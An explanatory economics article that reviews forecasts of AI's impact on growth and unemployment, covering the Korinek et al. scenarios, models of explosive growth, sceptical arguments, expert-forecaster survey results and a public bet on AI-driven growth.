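| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

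Growth is slow in the modest scenario and moderate in the substantial one. The substantial scenario's 5.4 percent would nevertheless exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s technology boom. It roughly matches what banks and consultancies were forecasting in 2023.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the affected share and diffusion each follow an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. The growth rates in the table are for a single year that falls on a steep part of the curve. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In the substantial scenario, about 3.4 points of the 8.3 percent gain in GDP come in the last twelve months. Once AI had spread to most of the work it could do, growth would stay well above 2 percent only if gains per task continued.

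### How easily the economy can add capital

The supply of capital is the least certain number in this calculation. The value of 3 is half of a published estimate for the very long run, but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing power, which investors around the world finance and builders can install within a year or two. They also rerun the model with other values.

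| Growth in capital for each 1% rise in its rental rate | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path, substantial | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| GDP above the no-AI path, extreme | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |

The AI is the same across each row. In the extreme scenario, changing only how easy it is to raise capital moves the GDP gain from 21 to 43 percent and determines whether the average wage rises or falls relative to a world without AI.

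A rough check suggests that the high figures are hard to reach by 2030. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. Adding 13.8 percent to it would take extra investment of around an eighth of GDP every year from mid-2026, and adding 56.3 percent would take more than half. All private investment in the US is normally a little under a fifth of GDP. The check is probably too harsh, because the model has a single kind of capital that wears out at 5 percent a year. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a firm that spends a given amount on AI each year holds much less equipment than the model implies. Even so, the extreme scenario needs an unprecedented investment boom as well as very capable AI, so someone could expect AI that capable and still doubt the 15 percent figure.

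### Unemployment

The model has two groups of workers, those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. Automation shrinks employment in the first group and raises demand for the second. Unemployment rises when people lose jobs in one group faster than they find jobs in the other.

In the substantial scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 3.9 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, a loss equal to about 2.4 percent of all workers. Employment in other occupations grows by 4.6 percent, which adds jobs for about 1.7 percent of all workers. The difference, a bit under one percent of workers, accounts for nearly all of the rise in unemployment from 3.8 to 4.6 percent.

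Three frictions determine how long people stay between jobs. Searching for work outside one's own field is much less effective than searching within it, and Korinek and colleagues assume a larger penalty in the substantial and extreme scenarios. Employers in growing occupations advertise only some of the jobs they need to fill each month. Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly, so firms lay off people they might otherwise have kept at lower pay.

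Forecast unemployment depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts, and economists have no agreed value for that speed. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap closes each year, which gives the 11.9 percent unemployment shown in the table for the extreme scenario. With the same AI but immediate pay adjustment, overall unemployment would be 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, though cognitive workers who kept their jobs would take very large pay cuts. If pay took seven years to close half the gap, unemployment would reach 15.2 percent. For comparison, annual average US unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

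Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Whether they do depends largely on how many new tasks emerge for people. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 percent of the work and new tasks replace only a quarter of that. If new tasks fully kept pace with automation, as they roughly did from 1947 to 1987, the model's approximation implies that cognitive employment would fall by less than half a percent. The case for large job losses therefore depends on AI being worse than earlier technologies at creating work for people. That is plausible if AI can also do the new tasks, but nobody has yet measured it.

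### What the model leaves out

The model has no recessions or financial crises. Firms adjust prices freely, so job losses never reduce sales elsewhere in the economy, whereas they do in the British "Transformation Economy" scenario. This omission could matter a lot in scenarios where many people lose their jobs. The model also leaves out an opposite effect, the boost to demand while data centres are being built.

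The model assumes that AI can't do physical work. Capable robots would widen the range of tasks that AI affects and take away some of the jobs that displaced office workers move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. If AI speeds up its own development, the model includes that effect only through the gain per task assumed for 2030. Leaving out robots and most of the feedback from AI to research probably makes the model underestimate growth in the later years.

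The scenarios also leave out government responses, political conflict and catastrophic risks. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, told Axios that the scenarios aren't "an inexorable march". A government that saw unemployment heading for 12 percent would presumably try to prevent it.

Korinek and colleagues state that the views in the paper are their own and don't necessarily represent those of Anthropic, whose institute published it. Acemoglu was among the outside economists who commented on a draft, and Anthropic says it didn't ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic's involvement is clearest in the data, which use Claude use as a proxy for AI use in general. Korinek and colleagues count assistive use at one half and rarely used tasks at zero, so their estimate of the affected share for 2026 is, if anything, probably too low. Readers who doubt any of these numbers can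 substitute their own in the formulas above or in the interactive version on Anthropic's website.

### What the public's answers imply

To compare their scenarios with what people expect, Korinek and colleagues commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI for the work it can do, whether it would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

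The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it can do. About 52 percent of respondents think AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees by then. While 39 percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 40 percent say it never will.

Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. In the median result for 2030, GDP is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, growth is 5.3 percent and unemployment is 4.6 percent. These figures are almost the same as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. Anthropic's guide gives the typical respondent's figures as 10 percent for GDP and around 5 percent for unemployment. The GDP figures may differ because 8.6 percent is the median of all respondents'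 individual results, while the model gives about 10 percent when run on the five median answers.

The match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030. Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's own values for inputs the survey didn't cover, such as new tasks and the supply of capital. The question about time savings was about today's AI, so the answers don't include any improvement people expect by 2030.

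The conversion from eight tasks to a share of the economy matters even more. It turns six of the eight tasks into 71 percent of cognitive work. But the survey also asked employed people what share of their working hours they spend on tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030, and the median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent. Using that figure would cut the affected share from 0.44 to about 0.17 and reduce the TFP gain by the same proportion, to less than half its size.

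Respondents to the Morning Consult survey did not forecast GDP. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast for growth around 2030 was 2.5 percent, less than half the rate the model derives from the Morning Consult answers. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

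## What could push growth far higher, and what would hold it back

Korinek and colleagues' model stops in 2030 and leaves out capable robots and most of the feedback from AI to research. Most arguments for much faster growth start from these missing factors. In a rich economy today, investment can add machines but not people, so each extra machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. If AI could do the workers' jobs, investment could add labor too, and returns would no longer have to fall.

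Using AI in research could push growth up further. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of AI in both production and research. In the paper's terms, AI in production lets capital "self-replicate", and AI in research lets it "self-improve". Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably have both effects.

### When growth speeds itself up

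One equation captures most of the argument. Output is *Y*, time is *t*, and *k* and *c* are constants:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*^*c*

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *kY*^(*c* − 1). What happens next depends on *c*:

- If *c* is less than 1, growth slows as the economy gets larger.
- If *c* equals 1, the economy grows at a constant rate.
- If *c* is greater than 1, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity on a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

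In words, growth accelerates if doubling everything that investment can add more than doubles output.

Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy by the date of the singularity. That date can be far off. It is 1/((*c* − 1)*g*) years away, where *g* is today's growth rate. If *c* is 1.25 and growth is 2 percent, the singularity is 200 years away, and the growth rate doubles only when the economy is sixteen times as large. If growth starts at 10 percent, the singularity is 40 years away. So a value of *c* above 1 doesn't produce explosive growth soon unless something else raises the growth rate first.

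Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show what decides whether growth accelerates. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In their model, output depends on TFP (*A*) and capital (*K*), and research spending (*I*) raises TFP:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

growth rate of *A* = constant × *I*^*λ* / *A*^*φ*

Here *β* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent, *λ* measures how much extra research spending helps, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

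*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1

A study of the US economy puts *λ*/*φ* at about 0.32, which means a lasting doubling of research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25 percent (2^0.32 = 1.25). People do most of the work today, so *β* is roughly capital's share of income, 0.4. Growth takes off only if *λ*/*φ* + *β* exceeds 1, and the sum is now 0.72. If AI could do all the work, doubling the capital stock would also double the workforce, so *β* would be close to 1 and the sum would be about 1.32. With *λ*/*φ* at 0.32, the threshold for *β* is 0.68.

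The same condition suggests that automating research alone would raise growth only temporarily, because *β* would stay near 0.4 if people still did most other work. But 0.32 is an average for the whole economy. Ideas may be easier to find in fields such as chip design, and progress there makes other research cheaper, so the feedback loop could be stronger than the average implies.

A similar loop may have operated before. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, attributes the long acceleration of world growth to a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when extra output stopped leading to more people. AI could restore it, because extra output can pay for more AI systems that do research.

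### AI workers and robots

Fast growth is possible even if technology never improves, as Erdil and Besiroglu show with a model in which a fixed share *s* of output is invested in machines and AI workers. In their model, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker that can do an average person's job costs less than about *s*^(10/7) × $150,000. If *s* is 20 percent, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country, that threshold is about $15,000.

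They estimate that an AI worker would cost about that much. They divide a rough figure for the brain's computing speed, 10^15 operations a second, by the computing power that a dollar of AI hardware bought in 2023. They assume that AI software can be as efficient as the brain, but nobody knows whether it can.

The 30 percent estimate depends heavily on its inputs. In their formula, growth is inversely proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power 0.7, so a worker costing $150,000 would bring growth of about 6 percent. They also assume that equipment wears out at much less than 30 percent a year. If AI hardware loses 20 percent of its value each year and other capital loses 5 percent, growth comes to about 15 percent. Growth could also be higher than they estimate, because they hold hardware prices constant and those prices have been falling for decades.

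Automation could also cause a burst of growth without any lasting acceleration. If it raises output tenfold and then has no further effect, growth averages 26 percent a year if the change takes ten years and 8 percent if it takes thirty.

A chip that matches a human brain would still need a robot to do physical work such as laying bricks. The growth economist Charles Jones argues that growth explodes once machines can do both cognitive and physical tasks. *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), a post on the blog survival8, describes how this could happen. The post is a write-up of a talk by an unnamed speaker that closely follows Jones's work. In this scenario, AI agents learn to write software, then to do AI research, then to do any job a person could do remotely. Large numbers of them design better chips and robots, and the robots take over physical work. The speaker finds this plausible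 but doesn't know whether it would take three years or twenty-five.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calls the physical stage an "industrial explosion". Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown it is possible but thinks his analysis gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The same objection applies to most of the models here, which assume that AI can replace people and show what would follow.

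### Work that stays human

Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI learns to produce for nothing, and the other half on things that nobody can speed up, such as nursing and live music. How far output can rise depends on how readily people switch to the free things, which is the *σ* (elasticity of substitution) in Korinek and colleagues' model. At zero, people want the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For values below 1, output can rise to at most

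- 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times its old level if the workers whom AI replaces find nothing else to do;
- 2^(1/(1 − *σ*)) times its old level if they all move into the human half and do as well as the people already there.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
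| 0.75 | 8.0 times | 16 times |

Under the strongest complementarity, output at most doubles, and only because the human half has twice as many workers. If this takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost ends. With *σ* at 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, output can quadruple.

Growth is limited because automated goods and services take a shrinking share of spending as they get cheaper, which is known as Baumol's effect. For example, farming employed 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent today, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, because machines made food cheap and people spent their extra income elsewhere. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If AI-made goods were 5 percent of spending, 50 percent annual growth in their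 output would add only about 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth.

Economists disagree about how much work will stay human. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where part of the value of a good or service is that a person provides it. Silicon Continent reports an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people paid half as much extra for exclusive ownership of an item when a machine had made it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that many people who raise such objections don't take seriously the idea of an AI that can flexibly substitute for people across a wide range of tasks. A patient might insist on a human nurse but not care whether a person does the hospital's accounts.

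Growth also depends on whether the work left to humans is essential. Restrepo, an economist who studies automation, distinguishes bottleneck work, which output needs to keep expanding, from supplementary work, such as playing in a string quartet, which people may value but growth doesn't need. If AI can do all the bottleneck work, the economy can keep growing however few string quartets there are. Measured growth could still be low if people spent most of their income on string quartets.

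Complementarity alone doesn't rule out a fast decade, however. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI development and its economic effects. Growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although explosive growth requires 50 to 70 percent. The formula above shows how this could happen. If AI makes 30 percent of spending free, *σ* is 0.5 and all displaced workers find other work, output roughly doubles (1/0.7² = 2.04). Growth is about 20 percent a year if the doubling takes four years and under 4 percent if it takes twenty.

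Sceptics often assume that AI will affect a smaller share of the economy. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the US and UK economies, and still raise total output by only 20 percent. Even 20 percent is a high estimate, because it requires people to want all the extra output at the old prices. With *σ* at 0.5, the gain would be about 13 percent. But a fifth of the economy looks too small a share, because AI can also do office work in hospitals, schools and building firms.

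### Power, chips and construction

AI workers need chips, electricity and buildings to house them. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats finance, hardware and electric power as the three possible limits on the growth of the US generative AI industry. Power has the longest delays. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), companies typically plan and build an AI data centre in two to three years, but connecting one to the grid can take four to ten years.

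An economy growing 30 percent a year nearly triples in four years, so it could be much larger by the time a grid connection requested at the start is ready. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* projects that US data centres will go from about 5 percent of the country's electricity demand to about 9 percent by 2030, and that they may absorb nearly half of the planned new capacity. Utilities are already straining to supply data centres, even though AI has barely begun to replace workers.

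Erdil and Besiroglu tested a version of this objection. When they added delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them, predicted growth fell only slightly. Their test doesn't cover a shortage of something that extra money can't quickly produce, such as land or transmission lines. They name land, energy and capital among their reasons for doubt, but complain that few critics calculate how much growth such shortages would still allow. The complaint is fair, since a shortage that prevents 30 percent growth may still allow 10 percent.

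Companies can also get around some limits by moving data centres to places with spare power or by generating their own. Limits on the whole economy are harder to escape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world lacks the resources to produce thirty times its present output with present methods. At 3.5 percent growth a year, the world economy would reach that size in about a century, which would leave time to invent other methods. At 30 percent, it would take thirteen years.

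### Rules and slow adoption

Regulation could keep AI out of much of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think it could prevent explosive growth, but only with lasting global coordination and control over many separate developers, which may be infeasible as training gets cheaper. This is true of rules on building AI, but rules on using it are easier to enforce, because a country can stop an AI system from prescribing drugs or approving a building plan without other countries' cooperation. Such rules already exist in medicine and law. If one large country lifted its restrictions and grew much faster, others would come under pressure to follow, so global coordination matters more over decades than over the next few years.

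Firms may also be slow to adopt AI even where its use is allowed. The personal computer took about twenty years to bring general productivity gains, and the Industrial Revolution took sixty, according to Platypus Economics' *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*. The talk on survival8 explains the delay using factories that switched from steam to electricity. A steam engine drove every machine from one central shaft, and electric motors brought gains only after owners rearranged the whole building around them.

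A general-purpose AI worker might spread faster than this, because a firm could give it an existing job without redesigning anything. But Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that adding AI to an economy is different from adding a million new workers. Many jobs are what they call "messy", and AI that can do most of a job still leaves a person to do the rest.

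### What Jones's simulations show

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti combine the feedback that could speed up growth and the constraints that could slow it in one model. They call these constraints "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The talk on survival8 describes simulations that match this work and are fitted to US data since the 1950s.

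Weak links have already limited the gains from computing. Computers have about a hundred million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US GDP that goes to owners of computing power fell from just under 4.5 percent in 2000 to about 3 percent. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The formula above gives the same result when *σ* is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02).

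If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in the simulations rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.3 percent by 2050, and takes centuries to reach 50 percent. In a much more aggressive scenario, machines improve by about 10 percent a year at every task in the economy, starting now. Growth then exceeds 25 percent by 2050, and the explosion is complete around 2060. The speaker thinks the actual path will fall between these two, and warns that scenarios with very different long-run outcomes look almost the same for the next 75 years.

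In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that nothing in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI, and that its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Coey finds the model very reasonable for measuring how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts that it will change an optimist's mind about the future. An optimist expects AI to remove the weak links one after another, much faster than earlier machines did. The aggressive simulation partly addresses this objection, since it automates everything at once and still takes until mid-century. But its 10 percent is an assumption, and an optimist would choose a higher number.

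### The case against double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI capabilities to keep improving explosively, but think annual growth above 10 percent in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year.

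They suggest that people ask how much richer they expect to be in fifteen years, rather than guess a growth rate. Being twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and being ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. This is a useful check, but the answer that feels natural may reflect a lifetime of 2 percent growth. An average also hides how growth varies from year to year. If growth stays at 2 percent for seven years and the economy still doubles in fifteen, it must grow by about 7 percent a year for the last eight.

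Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. They argue that it happens in practice only if all of these conditions hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
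- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

A long list of required conditions makes any outcome look unlikely. If each of the five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would hold about a third of the time, so the conclusion that much faster growth is unlikely depends on some of them being much less likely than that. Such growth probably doesn't require all five. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 percent growth with no improvement in technology, and cyber incidents would have to be very large to cancel growth on that scale. The case against much faster growth depends mainly on doubts about two conditions, rapid automation of the whole economy and continued spending on what AI automates, and Baumol's effect and slow adoption apply to these.

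Growth theorists give less attention to the condition that somebody must buy the output. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that few studies examine what higher productivity will be for. She compares the 15.4 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario to the pace that transformed China over a quarter of a century. But China's growth averaged nearer 10 percent, and the country could copy existing technology from elsewhere.

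Besiroglu draws the opposite lesson from such cases in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in *Asterisk* magazine. Many poorer countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones, and growth also accelerated after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Catch-up growth is weak evidence that a leading economy could grow as fast, because a leading economy would have to invent what the others imported. It is better evidence about what could hold growth back, since it shows that builders, schools and buyers can keep up with 10 percent growth for decades.

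Official statistics may also miss part of any boom, as Moll and Imas acknowledge. The newsletter Import AI reports an estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. Almost none of this shows up in GDP. People could therefore agree about what AI was doing for them but disagree about whether growth was fast.

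Moll and Imas think AI insiders expect too much partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed how people work. A critic could say economists extrapolate too, from a century and a half of 2 percent growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests the two groups still disagree, even when they have incentives to agree, because they start from different beliefs about how the world usually changes.

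Moll has also bet on his view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20 percent chance, so the bet shows only that Moll's side thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill's side thinks it is higher. The bet also sets a higher bar than Moll and Imas's essay does. Growth of 12 percent in 2032 would badly damage their argument, but it would not make Moll lose the bet.

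## How likely forecasters think each scenario is

The bet between Moll's side and MacAskill's is about a single year of very fast growth. Planners also need probabilities for less dramatic scenarios. The most detailed ones come from a survey that Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Chicago Fed and several universities ran between October 2025 and February 2026.

### How the survey worked

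The team invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and research institutions, or about one in forty of those invited. The team also surveyed 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for the best written explanations, but not for accuracy.

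Respondents forecast growth outright, taking everything into account, and then again under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

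An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are. Respondents also gave the probability that each scenario will best match the real world overall. For the outright and rapid forecasts, they gave a best guess, plus low and high figures with an 80 percent chance that the true value falls between them.

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those the team invited, and only two of the 69 came from its list of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference.

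### The odds of each scenario

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters leaned towards the slow scenario, giving it 45 percent and the rapid one 13 percent, while the public gave the rapid one 18 percent. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, close to the economists' 61. Forecasts differed far more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more.

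These odds may already be out of date. In February 2026, researchers put the same scenarios to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers questions about AI every month. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress 25 percent, compared with medians of 10 and 40 percent in the main survey. The two panels contain different people, so part of the gap may not reflect changing views.

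### The growth they expect

The table below gives median forecasts, with 80 percent intervals in brackets. "2030" means average annual growth over 2025–2029, and "2050" means average annual growth over 2045–2049.

| Group | 2030, outright | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, outright | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
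| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

Karger and colleagues quote a figure of about 4 percent for rapid progress, which matches the 2050 median for economists and AI experts together. The median for economists alone is lower.

For 2030, economists forecast 2.0 percent growth under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting these by the probability they assign to each scenario gives their overall forecast (0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5). If economists became certain of rapid progress, their growth forecast would rise by less than one percentage point.

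The reason they gave most often was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration, which would slow growth whatever AI does. Even so, their 2.5 percent forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expect between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. Some individuals expect faster growth, including Gad Levanon, who expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if the US avoids a recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

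Karger and colleagues also fitted a curve to each economist's answers and averaged the curves to estimate the odds of different growth rates. The median for 2030 is 2.5 percent, the line between slow and moderate growth, so economists as a group see roughly even odds of each. They consider fast growth a remote possibility. If AI progress is rapid, they see a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent for 2050, and so a less than 10 percent chance of growth above 10 percent. Rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, so the chance of fast growth by this route is less than 1.4 percent. AI experts think fast growth under rapid progress is considerably more likely than economists do.

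The 2030 forecasts are a weak guide to how very capable AI would affect growth. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth period ends a year earlier. The five-year average could also obscure a late boom, since growth of 2 percent a year for three years, then 2.5 percent and 8 percent, averages 3.3 percent.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compiled published estimates of the extra annual growth from AI, along with what each forecast assumes about jobs, the labour share and computing power. Early estimates include 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs in March 2023 and 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek two months later. Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a line Karger and colleagues quote. He thinks forecasters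 differ mainly over how good AI will get, rather than over how fast people will adopt it or how readily its output can replace what people produce.

Karger and colleagues tested this claim with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, and a decomposition divides that spread among its sources. For economists' growth forecasts, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
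|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

By this measure, disagreement about the economic effects of AI accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread in forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. But most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

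The result depends heavily on how little growth economists expect rapid progress to add. Not knowing which scenario will happen contributes a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) × *gap*²

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *gap* is how much higher expected growth is in that scenario than in the others. With *p* at 0.14 and a gap of about 1 point, this is 0.12, or roughly 5 percent of the total variance of 2.2. In an invented example that Karger and colleagues use to explain the method, one forecaster expects 8 percent growth under rapid progress and 2 percent otherwise, and the other expects 6 and 2.4 percent. The gap is then more than 5 points, and the same term accounts for 89 percent of the variance. A panel that expected rapid AI to transform the economy could therefore give a very different result.

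The method probably also understates disagreement about AI. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those is likelier counts as a dispute about economics. This matters little for 2030, because economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. If two economists' probabilities for these scenarios differed by 25 percentage points, their growth forecasts would differ by only 0.15 points. The problem is more serious for 2050, because two people can agree about AI in 2030 but disagree completely about the next twenty years of progress, and that would also count as disagreement about economics.

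Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI systems under the same label. They think this had little effect because, judging by the written explanations, most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

Cunningham may still be right about published estimates. Karger and colleagues say that Acemoglu's very low estimate and the explosive growth in Trammell and Korinek's models are partly compatible, because they apply similar mechanisms to very different AI. The survey by Karger and colleagues covers a narrower range of opinion, and within that range the LEAP results support them. LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely, but their median outright growth forecast for 2030 was the same 2.5 percent. If that pattern holds more widely, better measurements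 of AI capability won't settle the disagreement about growth, and planners would learn more from data on adoption and productivity.

### How far to trust the forecasts

None of the survey's growth forecasts can be checked until 2030, because the earliest covers 2025–2029. Karger and colleagues hope to see at that point which groups were most accurate. Growth was 2.1 percent in 2025. It would have to average about 2.6 percent from 2026 to 2029 to match the economists' unconditional forecast, and about 3.6 percent to match their forecast for rapid AI progress.

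The panel's estimate of 39 percent looks high for the slow scenario. Expert panels have underestimated recent gains in AI capability, and this one may have too. By METR's measure of 12-hour software tasks, the best models had nearly reached the scenario's 2030 standard for software by February 2026. The slow scenario could still be the best overall match, because METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work and software is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest.

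Correcting that mistake wouldn't change the growth forecast much, since it would rise by less than a percentage point even if rapid progress were certain. Economists may also be wrong about what such AI would do, which would be a more serious error. They have no example of an economy in which machines surpass people at most tasks, so they rely on the history of earlier technologies. The survey's interface also displayed historical growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues say this may have kept the forecasts too close to the past. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on geopolitical questions, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting growth in the 2040s.

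People who follow AI closely often give much higher odds. In a copy of *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 166 forecasters gave a 59 percent chance that world GDP would grow at least 30 percent in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for people. Neither estimate is directly comparable with the survey's. A single year of 30 percent growth is easier to reach than a high five-year average, and Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, but the difference is too large to come from wording alone.

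### Bets on fast growth

Unlike the survey, bets give people a reason to be accurate. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the August 2026 wager. The 15 percent rise in US output per person can come in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The bettors measure it from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

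The wager is three separate bets, all at 4 to 1. MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on it against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The stakes rise with inflation, but nobody has to set the money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations. In November, EconoTimes reported a version, also at 4 to 1, in which Moll risks $80,000 to win $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson against. Neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August terms, so the bet may have grown or the report may have confused it with another.

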